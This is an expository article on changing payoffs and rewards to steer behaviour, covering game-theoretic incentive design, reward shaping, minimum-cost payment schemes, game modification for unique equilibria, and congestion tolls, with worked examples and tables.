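# Changing rewards to change behaviour: incentive design in games and reward shaping in reinforcement learning

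## Games, learning agents and what a change of reward does

Incentive design studies how an outside party can change what people, firms or programs do by changing what they gain or lose by it. For example, a city may charge drivers to enter a crowded district, or a shop may pay customers to return empty bottles. Reward shaping is a closely related practice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Engineers often add extra rewards along the way so that the program learns faster, but they normally still want it to end up good at the original task.

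In both games and reinforcement learning, a designer is an outside party who can change the agents' payoffs or rewards but does not choose their actions. Reward redesign means changing those payoffs or rewards in order to change what the agents end up doing, and the target is the behaviour the designer wants. Understanding when this works requires some game theory and some theory of learning agents.

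### One-shot games

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose once, at the same time. The standard small example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with players named Row and Column. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
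| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore better for Row whatever Column does, by 2 in the first case and by 1 in the second. An action is dominant if it is at least as good as every alternative whatever the other players do, and sometimes better. It is strictly dominant if it is always better. Defection is strictly dominant for both players.

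Many games have no dominant actions. The usual prediction for these games is a Nash equilibrium, a profile of strategies (one for each player) from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the dilemma. A player who switched alone from mutual defection to cooperation would drop from 1 to 0, whereas either player could gain 2 by defecting from mutual cooperation. Yet the players earn 6 in total when both cooperate and only 2 when both defect. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a designer who asks only for equilibrium play in this game is asking for the lower total.

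Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and a player's payoff is then an average over the possible outcomes. Suppose Row cooperates with probability 0.5 and Column with probability 0.25. Both cooperate with probability 0.125, only Row cooperates with probability 0.375, only Column with 0.125, and neither with 0.375. Row's expected payoff is

0.125 × 3 + 0.375 × 0 + 0.125 × 5 + 0.375 × 1 = 1.375,

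and the same sum for Column comes to 2.625. Randomising does nothing for Row here, who would earn 2 against this opponent by always defecting. In other games it is essential. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, someone always wants to switch after any definite pair of choices. The only equilibrium has both players choosing heads half the time.

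### Decisions that unfold over time

A learning agent usually faces a sequence of decisions, and the standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward for each move, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

A two-state example, shortened from a longer corridor in Garrido-Merchán, is enough to define the remaining terms. A robot in a corridor can walk or wait. Walking takes it to the exit with probability 0.8 and leaves it in the corridor with probability 0.2. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. The robot cannot leave the exit once it gets there. The discount factor is 0.9.

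A policy is a rule that selects an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards. If the robot always walks, the value V of the corridor satisfies

V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V,

so V = 0.8 / 0.82, or about 0.976. The Q-value of an action is the expected sum from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. Walking has a Q-value of 0.976. Waiting one step and then walking has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.976, or about 0.878, so walking is the better choice and the policy of always walking is optimal.

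A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, extends an MDP to several agents. Each agent has its own reward, and the agents' joint actions determine the next state. A Markov game with one agent is an MDP, and one with a single state is a repeated normal-form game.

Repeated play also needs a measure of how well an agent has learned. Regret is how much more a learner would have earned by always playing its best single action in hindsight, holding fixed what the others did. Over T rounds, with a standing for one fixed action,

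regret = max over a of Σₜ [ payoff from a against the others' actions in round t − payoff actually earned in round t ].

Two players who cooperate for ten rounds of the dilemma earn 30 each. Constant defection against the same ten moves would have earned either player 50, so each has a regret of 20. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round goes to zero as play continues. In the dilemma, every round of cooperation adds at least 1 to the regret measured against constant defection, so a no-regret learner must cooperate in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. In general, the guarantee is weaker. Garrido-Merchán stresses that the joint play of no-regret learners approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint play that no player could improve on by committing in advance to one fixed action. That set contains every Nash equilibrium and often many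 other patterns.

### Every intervention as an added term

Economists and reinforcement learning researchers describe their interventions in different words, but the arithmetic is the same:

new payoff = old payoff + added term.

In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) study a designer who can promise money to the players of an existing game but cannot fine them or forbid any action. They write the new payoffs as U + V, where U is the old payoff and V is the promised payment, which is never negative. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) writes a learning agent's new reward as R + F, where R is the old reward and F may depend on the current state, the action and the next state. A toll or fine is a negative added term. Multiplying a payoff u by 5 can also be written as an addition, since it is the same as adding 4u.

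Unlike a plain bonus, the added term in a game can depend on what every player does, so a designer can promise money for outcomes that the players then avoid. The realised payment, which is what the designer pays given the actions taken, may therefore be far below the total promised.

### Added terms that never matter in a one-shot game

Some changes to a player's payoffs cannot alter the player's best choice in any one-shot game. One is multiplication by a positive number. The other is the addition of any amount that depends only on the other players' actions. Together they give

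new payoff to player i = αᵢ × (old payoff to player i) + cᵢ(the others' actions), with αᵢ > 0.

A player chooses between two actions by comparing their payoffs with the other players' actions held fixed. The amount cᵢ is added to both payoffs, so it cancels. The positive multiplier αᵢ changes the size of the difference but not its sign. The same holds when players randomise, because averaging over the others' actions also preserves the sign of the difference. Each player can have a different multiplier, and the added amount can differ for every combination of the others' actions.

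The dilemma makes a convenient check. The table gives Row's payoffs after several changes, with Column's payoffs as before.

| Change to Row's payoffs | Column cooperates: Row cooperates / defects | Column defects: Row cooperates / defects | Row's gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 | 2 or 1 |
| Multiply by 5 | 15 / 25 | 0 / 5 | 10 or 5 |
| Add 10 if Column cooperates | 13 / 15 | 0 / 1 | 2 or 1 |
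| Multiply by 5, then add 10 if Column cooperates | 25 / 35 | 0 / 5 | 10 or 5 |
| Add 3 if Row cooperates | 6 / 5 | 3 / 1 | −1 or −2 |

Only the last change gives Row a reason to cooperate, because it is the only one in which the added amount is higher if Row cooperates. The bonus of 10 is more than three times as large but gives Row no reason to cooperate, because Row cannot affect whether it arrives.

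The condition concerns the other players' actions, not their payoffs. Suppose the designer adds Column's payoff to Row's. If Column cooperates, Row now earns 6 from cooperating and 5 from defecting. If Column defects, Row earns 5 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. Cooperation becomes strictly dominant because Row's action affects what Column earns.

*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) proves that any transformation that rewrites each player's payoffs outcome by outcome and preserves the Nash equilibria of every game must have the form above. Other changes can still preserve the equilibria of a particular game. A bonus of 0.5 for cooperating does not have that form, but it leaves defection strictly dominant in the dilemma, ahead by 1.5 or 0.5 depending on what the other player does. The same bonus would change the choice in a game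 where the temptation to defect was small enough. A designer who knows the game can therefore change its payoffs in more ways without affecting behaviour, while one who wants to change behaviour must make the bonus large enough to outweigh the gain from defecting.

A change in payoffs that leaves behaviour the same can still affect players' welfare. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, call the part of a game's payoffs that depends only on the others' actions its nonstrategic component. They showed that changing this component alone can make a game's Nash equilibria coincide with its Pareto optimal outcomes, those in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is enough to pay each player 4 whenever the other defects. Mutual defection then yields 5 each, mutual cooperation still yields 3 each, and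 a lone cooperator gets 4 while the lone defector gets 5. Defection remains strictly dominant by the same margins as before, 2 if the other player cooperates and 1 if the other defects. Both players therefore still defect, but they now reach the best available outcome, and the designer pays them 8 in total.

### Players who do not simply maximise

All of this assumes that players always choose the action with the highest payoff, however small the margin, but many learning programs don't choose this way. A common rule, the softmax, picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its payoff, so better actions are more likely but not certain. Against a cooperating Column, a softmax player with the original payoffs defects with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. Multiplying the payoffs by 5 raises this above 99.99%. Rescaling can therefore change a softmax player's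 behaviour a good deal, but adding an amount that depends only on Column's action still has no effect, because it cancels.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, depart from the prediction in less orderly ways. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The prompts stated the outcomes as penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, and the researchers multiplied all four by ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. Over 10,000 games, every model's cooperation rate changed with the scale. Grok 4.20's rate varied most, from 27% at one scale to 91% at another, and Claude Haiku 4.5's varied least, from 37% to 45%. The direction of the change differed between models, and the largest departures came when the penalties were small fractions.

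This does not refute the theorem, which covers players who care only about the stated payoffs. The prompts also described a criminal interrogation and told each model that it was cooperative or selfish, and these details stay the same when the penalties grow. Han and colleagues cannot tell whether the models reacted to the size of the numbers or to how they were written. Either way, when the players are language models, the units in which a designer states a payment may affect behaviour.

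### What changes when the game continues

Adding the same reward to every action doesn't change the best action in a one-shot choice, but it can change the best policy when decisions unfold over time. Suppose the designer gives the corridor robot an extra reward of 0.12 for every step that begins in the corridor, whether it walks or waits. Always walking is then worth 0.92 / 0.82, or about 1.12, while waiting forever is worth 0.12 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.2, so the optimal robot never leaves. This reward doesn't depend on the current action, but it does depend on the state, which the robot's earlier actions determine. If the robot also received 0.12 per step forever after exiting, every policy would gain the same 1.2 and walking would be best again.

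Some harmless changes carry over from games to learning agents. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) lists positive rescaling, along with changes that move reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if 80% of the robot's attempts to walk succeed, it could receive 0.8 for each attempt instead of 1 for each success. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell found a family of state-dependent bonuses that also leaves the best policy unchanged.

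A designer who wants a particular outcome has the opposite concern. Paying each player of the dilemma 3 for cooperating makes cooperation strictly dominant, for a realised payment of 6 in total. It is not obvious from the payoff table whether a cheaper promise would also get both players to cooperate. If the players are learning agents rather than perfectly rational, it is also not obvious that the promise would work at all.

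The subject therefore centres on two questions: which added terms leave behaviour unchanged, and which produce a behaviour the designer has chosen and at what cost.

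## Payments that make a chosen outcome the only rational one

A designer can get both players of the dilemma to cooperate by promising them money and actually paying out only 4, which is the minimum possible. This minimum comes from a formula that Monderer and Tennenholtz proved for single outcomes of finite games. They call the general approach k-implementation, where k is the most the designer may have to pay.

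Before play, the designer promises each player a non-negative payment for each possible outcome. The designer must be able to observe the actions, and the players must trust it to pay. The theory assumes little more about the players than that they avoid dominated actions. An action is dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Players need not predict one another or reach an equilibrium. A promise implements a target set of outcomes if, with the payments included, only outcomes in that set remain once every player has discarded its dominated actions. The cost of the promise is the largest total payment at any remaining outcome.

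### Two promises that cost nothing

In Monderer and Tennenholtz's first example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast provider earns 6, and an agent alone on the slow one earns 4. If both choose the same provider, its speed halves, so each earns 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one.

| | Agent 2 fast | Agent 2 slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
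| **Agent 1 slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The agents do best when they choose different providers. The game has two equilibria in which they do so, but the payoffs don't determine which agent takes the fast provider. In a third equilibrium, each agent picks the fast provider with probability 0.8, so they collide 68% of the time and earn only 3.6 each on average.

Suppose the designer wants agent 1 to choose the fast provider and agent 2 to choose the slow one. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 the same payment if both choose slow.

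| | Agent 2 fast | Agent 2 slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 fast** | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1 slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

If agent 2 uses the fast provider, agent 1 now earns 13 by choosing fast and 4 by choosing slow. If agent 2 uses the slow provider, agent 1 earns 6 by choosing fast and 2 by choosing slow. Agent 2 earns 4 by choosing slow and 3 by choosing fast if agent 1 uses the fast provider, and 12 and 6 respectively if agent 1 uses the slow one. Fast is therefore strictly dominant for agent 1 and slow for agent 2, so they split up as the designer wanted. Neither of the two outcomes that carry a payment occurs, so the designer pays nothing.

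Each promise works like an insurance policy. Agent 1's only reason to avoid the fast provider was the risk of meeting agent 2 there, and the promise covers the loss if that happens. Smaller promises of 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2 would make the same actions dominant, though with ties. They would also cost the designer less if agents make mistakes. If agent 2 accidentally chooses the fast provider in 1% of plays, a promise of 10 to agent 1 costs the designer an average of 0.1 per play, while a promise of 1 costs 0.01.

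### The price of a single outcome

Write z for the target outcome, zᵢ for player i's action in it, and z₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone else. The most that player i could gain by deviating from the target alone is

gᵢ = max over xᵢ of [ Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) ].

This is never negative, because the player can always stay with zᵢ and gain 0. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that, in a finite game where every player has at least two actions, the lowest cost of implementing z is the sum of these gains:

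k(z) = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ.

The proof has two halves. The first shows that the designer cannot pay less. Suppose a promise V leaves zᵢ as player i's only undominated action. In a finite game, some undominated action dominates each dominated one, so zᵢ must dominate every alternative. In particular, zᵢ must do at least as well as any xᵢ when the others play their target actions:

Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) + Vᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) + Vᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ).

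The last step holds because payments are never negative. The payment to player i at the target is therefore at least the gain from switching to xᵢ. This is true for every xᵢ, so the payment is at least gᵢ. The players play the target, so the designer actually pays this amount.

The second half shows that the designer need not pay more. It pays player i nothing for any action other than zᵢ. If player i chooses zᵢ and the others choose x₋ᵢ, it pays

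Vᵢ(zᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = max over xᵢ of [ Uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ] + δ(x₋ᵢ),

where δ is 0 if the others play their target actions and 1 if they do not. Against the others' target actions, zᵢ then does at least as well as the best alternative. Against anything else it is better by at least 1, so it dominates. At the target itself the payment is exactly gᵢ, which completes the proof.

The paper's formula mistakenly has z₋ᵢ instead of x₋ᵢ inside the brackets. In the provider game, this would make the bracket 0 everywhere, and agent 2's promise would be only 1 where it has to be at least 4.

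An outcome therefore costs the designer nothing exactly when no player could gain by deviating from it, that is, when it is a Nash equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria, the designer can choose any of them without paying. The table applies the formula to the provider game and the prisoner's dilemma.

| Target | Gains from deviating | Price |
|---|---|---|
| One agent fast, the other slow | 0 and 0 | 0 |
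| Both agents fast | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Both agents slow | 4 and 4 | 8 |
| Both players defect | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| One player cooperates, the other defects | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Both players cooperate | 2 and 2 | 4 |

The formula can fail in infinite games. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe a game in which player 1 can either take a special action or name any number strictly between 0 and 1. Naming a number earns that number, while the special action earns 0.5 or 10, depending on player 2. Every number is dominated by a larger one, so the special action is the only undominated choice. But naming 0.9 earns more than the special action when that action earns 0.5, so the formula gives a positive payment for an action that player 1 would take anyway. They show that the formula holds for infinite games with continuous payoffs and compact action sets (roughly, closed and bounded ones), where this problem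 cannot arise.

### Bonuses and fines

In the dilemma, a flat bonus of 2 for cooperating is enough to make cooperation dominant for both players. If the other player cooperates, cooperating and defecting both earn 5. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. A designer who wants to break the tie in the first case can pay slightly more than 2. When both players cooperate, the designer pays a total of 4, which equals the increase in their combined earnings before bonuses, from 2 to 6. Under a fixed promise, this comes to 4,000 over 1,000 plays, although a designer who faces learning agents may be able to vary the payments from round to round.

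A designer who can impose fines does much better. The table shows one player's payoffs under a bonus and a fine of 2.5. Both are slightly above the minimum, so the preference is strict.

| Change | Other cooperates: cooperate / defect | Other defects: cooperate / defect | Designer pays if both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 | 0 |
| Bonus of 2.5 for cooperating | 5.5 / 5 | 2.5 / 1 | 5 |
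| Fine of 2.5 for defecting | 3 / 2.5 | 0 / −1.5 | 0 |

The bonus and the fine create identical incentives. In both cases the player gains 0.5 by cooperating if the other cooperates and 1.5 if the other defects. Payoffs are 2.5 lower under the fine than under the bonus in every outcome, so the only difference is who pays.

A lone defector earns 5, and a designer who can only offer bonuses cannot lower that figure. The designer must instead raise the payoff from mutual cooperation to 5, and has to pay the bonuses because mutual cooperation is the outcome that occurs. A fine above 2 would bring the lone defector's payoff below the 3 that each player earns from mutual cooperation, and nobody pays the fine when both cooperate. The same method works for any outcome of any finite game. The designer fines each player for leaving the target action and sets the fine above the most that player could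 ever gain by leaving it. The price k(z) is therefore the amount a designer has to pay because it cannot impose fines.

The power of fines is limited, because players who are free to leave will accept a fine only if they still do well enough under it. In the dilemma, a fine that produces mutual cooperation leaves each player with 3, up from 1 before. Fines that make Row cooperate while Column defects leave Row with 0, so Row would do better to leave if it could secure more elsewhere. Under a system of fines, an agent that makes a mistake also pays for it, whereas under a system of promises the designer may have to pay.

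### When several outcomes are acceptable

A designer who would accept any of several outcomes may be able to pay less. In matching pennies with a stake of 1, securing any single outcome costs 2, because the loser could gain 2 by switching. Allowing all four outcomes costs nothing. Finding the cheapest promise of payments is difficult.

Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, give a small example in which player 1 has three actions and player 2 has two.

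| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Middle** | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The designer wants player 2 to choose Left and player 1 to choose anything except Middle. For player 1, one of the two acceptable actions has to dominate Middle. Top would need an extra 1 when player 2 chooses Left, and Bottom would need an extra 2, so the designer should make Top the dominant action. Player 2 is indifferent between Left and Right, so a promise of 0.1 is enough to break the tie. Attaching this promise to Top and Left would bring the total payment to 1.1, but attaching it to Middle and Left would keep the total at 1, because player 1 now avoids Middle.

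This can be done by hand because player 1 has only one unwanted action. In a larger game, the designer must pick an acceptable action to dominate each unwanted action of each player. These choices interact, since a promise is free only if it depends on actions that the other players have discarded. Chen and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even with two players and a budget of zero, so no algorithm can solve it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game unless P = NP.

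Their proof turns a known hard puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide, given a collection of elements and a list of three-element sets, whether some of the sets cover every element exactly once. In the game, each player has an unwanted action for each element and an acceptable action for each pairing of an element with a set that contains it. To suppress an element's action at no cost, the designer has to choose a set containing that element. If the chosen sets overlap, the designer has to pay at an outcome that can actually occur, which breaks the budget. The payoffs also make player 2 always want to be one element ahead of player 1, so the designer cannot leave any element out. A free promise therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

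Monderer and Tennenholtz claimed that the problem is NP-hard for general target sets, and that a fast algorithm solves the exact version, in which every acceptable outcome must remain possible. Chen and colleagues recount that Eidenbenz and co-authors later found an error in the hardness proof and showed that the algorithm can give suboptimal results. Deng, Tang and Zheng then proved that the general problem is hard with six players. Chen and colleagues later proved this for two players and showed that the exact version is also NP-hard. The general problem remains hard even when each player has two actions and a payoff that depends on three other players.

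The exact version is still manageable for small games. For a large class of games, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that solves it by trying every way of matching unwanted actions with acceptable ones. If two players each have three acceptable and five unwanted actions, there are 3¹⁰ (59,049) combinations. If each has twenty unwanted actions instead of five, there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁹.

The same paper generalises the result that a designer can implement a Nash equilibrium at no cost. In the general version, the designer has a list of acceptable actions for each player. The designer can confine the players to these lists at no cost if, for every action off a player's list, some action on it does at least as well for that player whatever the others choose from their lists. When each list holds a single action, this condition is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

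### Promises between players

The designer can be one of the players. Suppose Row can make binding promises to Column in the dilemma. Row offers to pay Column slightly more than 2 if both cooperate, and slightly more than 1 if Column cooperates while Row defects. Cooperation is then strictly dominant for Column. Row defects, collects 5 and pays Column about 1, keeping almost 4. Column gets slightly more than the 1 it would have had without the offer. The players' total rises from 2 to 5, still less than the 6 they would get if both cooperated, and nearly all of the gain goes to Row.

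Now suppose that each player undertakes to pay the other 2.5 whenever it defects. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Row defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is strictly dominant for both players, and no money enters from outside because the adjustments to their payoffs sum to zero at every outcome. In effect, each player faces a fine that is paid to the other. Receiving this money does not distort either player's choice, because the amount each receives depends only on what the other does. The argument about fines therefore still holds, and a designer who can move money between players can enforce any single outcome of a finite game without spending anything. It is less clear whether the players would set up such an arrangement themselves. Row earns 3 under the mutual undertaking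 and almost 4 under its own one-sided promise, so it would prefer the one-sided promise if it alone could make commitments.

*Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates transfers of this kind with two companies that bottle water from the same spring. Each company chooses whether to pollute the spring. The first has a filter that can handle the pollution from one company but not from both, and the second has no filter. If exactly one company pollutes, only the first can sell good water, and it gains an advantage of 1. Otherwise they share the market equally and the advantage is 0. In the only equilibrium, each company pollutes with probability 1/2.

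A government could fine any polluter and give the money to its rival. Once the fine exceeds 1, the only equilibrium is for neither company to pollute, and nobody pays. The second company has no reason to pollute if the first does not, so the government could get the same result by fining only the first company, and only when it pollutes alone. In the paper's calculation, this reduces the first company's advantage in that case from 1 to −0.01 and leaves the rest of the table unchanged.

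### Targets that involve chance

A designer may want players to randomise, for instance to spread traffic across every road or to keep a game varied. A promise of payment that depends only on the actions taken cannot make a mixed strategy strictly dominant. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is an average over the actions it uses, so at least one of those actions always does at least as well as the mixture.

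An exception arises when the designer can see the probabilities themselves. For example, an administrator who runs programs submitted by users could read the code and pay according to how each program randomises. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that every mixed equilibrium is then free to implement. They obtain a similar result for a designer who sees only the actions, provided a device coordinates the players' choices.

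Wu and colleagues instead make the mixed target the game's only Nash equilibrium, so players who look for an equilibrium can find only the target. This requires more of the players than k-implementation does, because avoiding dominated actions is no longer enough to bring them to the target.

Their method covers two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A single table R describes such a game. Its entry Rᵢⱼ is the amount the row player wins from the column player when the players choose row i and column j. The designer changes the entries of R, so any amount an adjustment gives one player is taken from the other. Let p and q be the target probabilities for the rows and columns. The support of a strategy is the set of actions it uses with positive probability, and the value v is the row player's expected winnings.

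The target is the unique equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold. The first concerns indifference:

- against q, every row in the support of p earns exactly v, and every other row earns less than v;
- against p, every column in the support of q costs the column player exactly v, and every other column costs more than v.

These requirements make the target an equilibrium but don't make it unique. If every entry in a two-by-two table is 0, any pair of full mixtures satisfies them. The second condition removes such cases. Take the part of R that covers only the supported rows and columns, call it S, and form the matrix

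M = [ S, −1 ; 1, 0 ],

which has an extra column of −1s on the right, an extra row of 1s at the bottom and a 0 in the corner. M must be invertible. The indifference requirements for the rows, together with the fact that the column probabilities sum to 1, form a system of linear equations for those probabilities and the value. M is the table of coefficients. If it is invertible, the system has only one solution. If it is not, at least one player can shift its probabilities slightly without giving the other any reason to react, and this produces a second equilibrium.

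An invertible matrix must be square, so the two players must randomise over the same number of actions. Suppose the row player mixes two rows while the column player always chooses the same column. Both rows give the row player the same payoff against that column, and the column player strictly prefers it to the others. The row player can then change its mixture slightly and neither player will gain by switching, so the equilibrium is not unique.

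Wu and colleagues proved that equal supports are also sufficient, provided that the designer's acceptable range for the value includes a number strictly between −b and b, where b is a cap on the size of any payoff. Their proof constructs a suitable game for every such target, which they call extended rock-paper-scissors. It arranges the k supported actions in a circle and numbers them from 0 to k − 1. Action i loses to the next action round the circle and beats the one after that, with stakes

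loss = c / (pᵢ qᵢ₊₁), win = c / (pᵢ qᵢ₊₂),

where c is a constant that keeps the stakes at or below 1. Against q, the row player meets the next action with probability qᵢ₊₁, so its expected loss is c / pᵢ. Its expected win is also c / pᵢ, and the two cancel. The columns balance in the same way. Outside the supports, a player who strays alone loses 1. With three actions at one third each, the result is ordinary rock-paper-scissors. If the designer wants both players to choose rock half the time and the other two actions a quarter of the time each, the construction gives the following winnings for the row player.

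| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Paper** | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Rounds that involve rock have half the stakes of rounds between paper and scissors.

### Finding the smallest change

The construction proves that a suitable game exists, but a designer usually starts from an existing game and wants to change it as little as possible. All the conditions except invertibility are linear in the entries of R, which makes them easy for standard optimisation software. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Relax and Perturb, therefore leaves invertibility out at first. It solves for the table that changes the original game least while meeting the indifference conditions, with a small margin in place of each strict inequality and a little room below the payoff cap. It then adds a small random multiple of the extended rock-paper-scissors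 game for the same target.

This addition leaves the supported actions balanced and the value unchanged, because the extra game contributes 0 to both. It also makes M invertible with probability 1. The random multiple should be smaller than the margin, because a negative multiple makes the unsupported actions slightly more attractive. As the margins shrink, the cost approaches the lowest possible. In a test on a four-by-four game, the cost had effectively converged once the margins reached 0.0001.

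Cost can be one-time or per-round. The one-time cost is the sum of the absolute changes to the payoff entries, as if the designer paid for each edit. The per-round cost counts a change only when the players reach that entry, so it corresponds to the realised payment. The table gives one-time costs from Wu and colleagues' small examples. The first figure is the sum of the rounded changes they report.

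| Original game | What the designer wants | One-time cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified two-finger Morra | Same equilibrium, with the value raised from −1/12 to 0 | about 0.32 |
| Bottled water | Neither company pollutes | 1.01 |
| Rock-paper-scissors-Spock-lizard | Spock and lizard a third of the time each, instead of all five actions equally | 1.33 |
| Rock-paper-scissors-fire-water | All five actions equally, instead of fire and water a third of the time each | 4 |
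| Classic two-finger Morra | All four actions equally | 4 |

In the fire and water game, the algorithm only raises the stake between those two actions from 1 to 3. This changes the payoffs by a total of 4, compared with 8 for replacing the game with rock-paper-scissors-Spock-lizard, which already has the desired equilibrium. Fire meets water in 2 of the 25 equally likely combinations, and the designer then has to transfer an extra 2, so the average extra transfer is only 0.16 per round. The last row of the table shows that a change can also make a fair game unfair. Classic two-finger Morra has a value of 0, but after the change the row player loses 0.25 per round on average, because the designer had placed no limit on the value and the smallest change that produced the desired equilibrium also shifted it.

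If the target is a single outcome, the per-round cost can be zero even when that outcome was not originally an equilibrium. In matching pennies, suppose the designer wants both players to show heads, which wins 1 for the row player. The column player would rather switch to tails and win 1. The designer can change that entry so that the column player loses 1.01 to the row player, and leave the other three entries alone. Heads is then strictly dominant for the row player, and the column player's best reply is heads. Rational players don't reach the changed entry, so the designer pays nothing, whereas bonuses alone would cost 2 per play.

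The method also scales well, taking roughly 10 seconds on a laptop for random games with up to 512 actions per player. Checks confirmed that the target was the unique equilibrium each time.

### Zero-sum games with several stages

Wu and colleagues extend the method to zero-sum Markov games that last a fixed number of periods, H. The designer can change the rewards but not the probabilities of moving between states. The target specifies how both players should randomise in every state and period, including states they would never reach by following it.

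In each state, the players face a one-shot game whose entries combine the immediate reward with the value of what comes next:

entry for (i, j) = reward for (i, j) + expected value of the next state after (i, j).

The target is the unique equilibrium of the whole game exactly when it is the unique equilibrium of each of these stage games. The two supports must therefore have equal size in every state and period, and the acceptable range for the total value must include a number strictly between −Hb and Hb.

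Later rewards affect earlier behaviour through the second term. Suppose the first period is matching pennies with a stake of 1, and that two heads lead to a state worth 1 to the row player while any other outcome leads to a state worth 0. The entry for two heads is 1 + 1 = 2, and in equilibrium each player shows heads only 40% of the time. The designer can restore equal chances by lowering the immediate reward for two heads from 1 to 0. The designer therefore has to know the later values before setting the earlier rewards. If the designer places no limit on the overall value and the cost adds up over states and periods, it can work backwards from the last period and solve one small problem at a time. Tests with 10 states, two actions per player and up to 512 periods also produced correct solutions.

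The proof of uniqueness relies on the fact that if a zero-sum game has two equilibria, pairing the row strategy from one with the column strategy from the other gives a third. Games with partly shared interests lack this property. In the provider game, each equilibrium puts one agent on the fast provider and the other on the slow one, but combining agent 1's action from one equilibrium with agent 2's from the other puts both on the same provider. Wu and colleagues leave the extension to such games, and to games with more than two players, as an open problem.

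## Rewards that charge each agent for its effect on others

A designer who wants an efficient result often doesn't know which actions would produce it. For example, a city can measure how long drivers' journeys take without knowing which drivers should take which road. It can still change each driver's payoff so that whatever is better for the driver is also better for traffic as a whole. The usual method is to charge each agent for its externality, the harm its choice does to everyone else.

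### Tolls on a congested road

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou proposed charging people for their effect on others, and the simplest example is named after him. Two roads connect two towns. The wide road always takes 1 hour, and the narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. No single driver noticeably affects x. The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so selfish drivers all choose it and each spends 1 hour.

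A planner who could assign routes would minimise the average time,

x · x + (1 − x) · 1,

which is lowest at x = 1/2. Half the drivers would then need 30 minutes and the rest 60, an average of 0.75 hours. Selfish driving therefore costs 4/3 as much as the optimum. This ratio, the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, is the price of anarchy. Garrido-Merchán notes that it never exceeds 4/3 in networks where each delay is a constant plus a multiple of the traffic, and that the same bound covers the average result of no-regret learners. Steeper delays can do more damage, as *Resource Augmentation* (2020) shows. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, selfish drivers still spend 1 hour each, but the optimum falls to about 0.28.

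The right toll follows from a derivative. If each of x drivers on a road spends ℓ(x) hours, their total time is xℓ(x), and extra traffic raises it at the rate

ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x).

The first term is the driver's own travel time. The second is the delay the driver causes everyone else, and the Pigouvian toll equals this delay. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) gives the general rule that a toll of xℓ′(x) on each road, calculated at the optimal traffic, makes selfish route choice reproduce the optimum. On the narrow road, ℓ′(x) = 1 and the optimal traffic is x = 1/2, so the toll is worth half an hour. Drivers then compare x + 0.5 on that road with 1 on the other and settle at x = 1/2.

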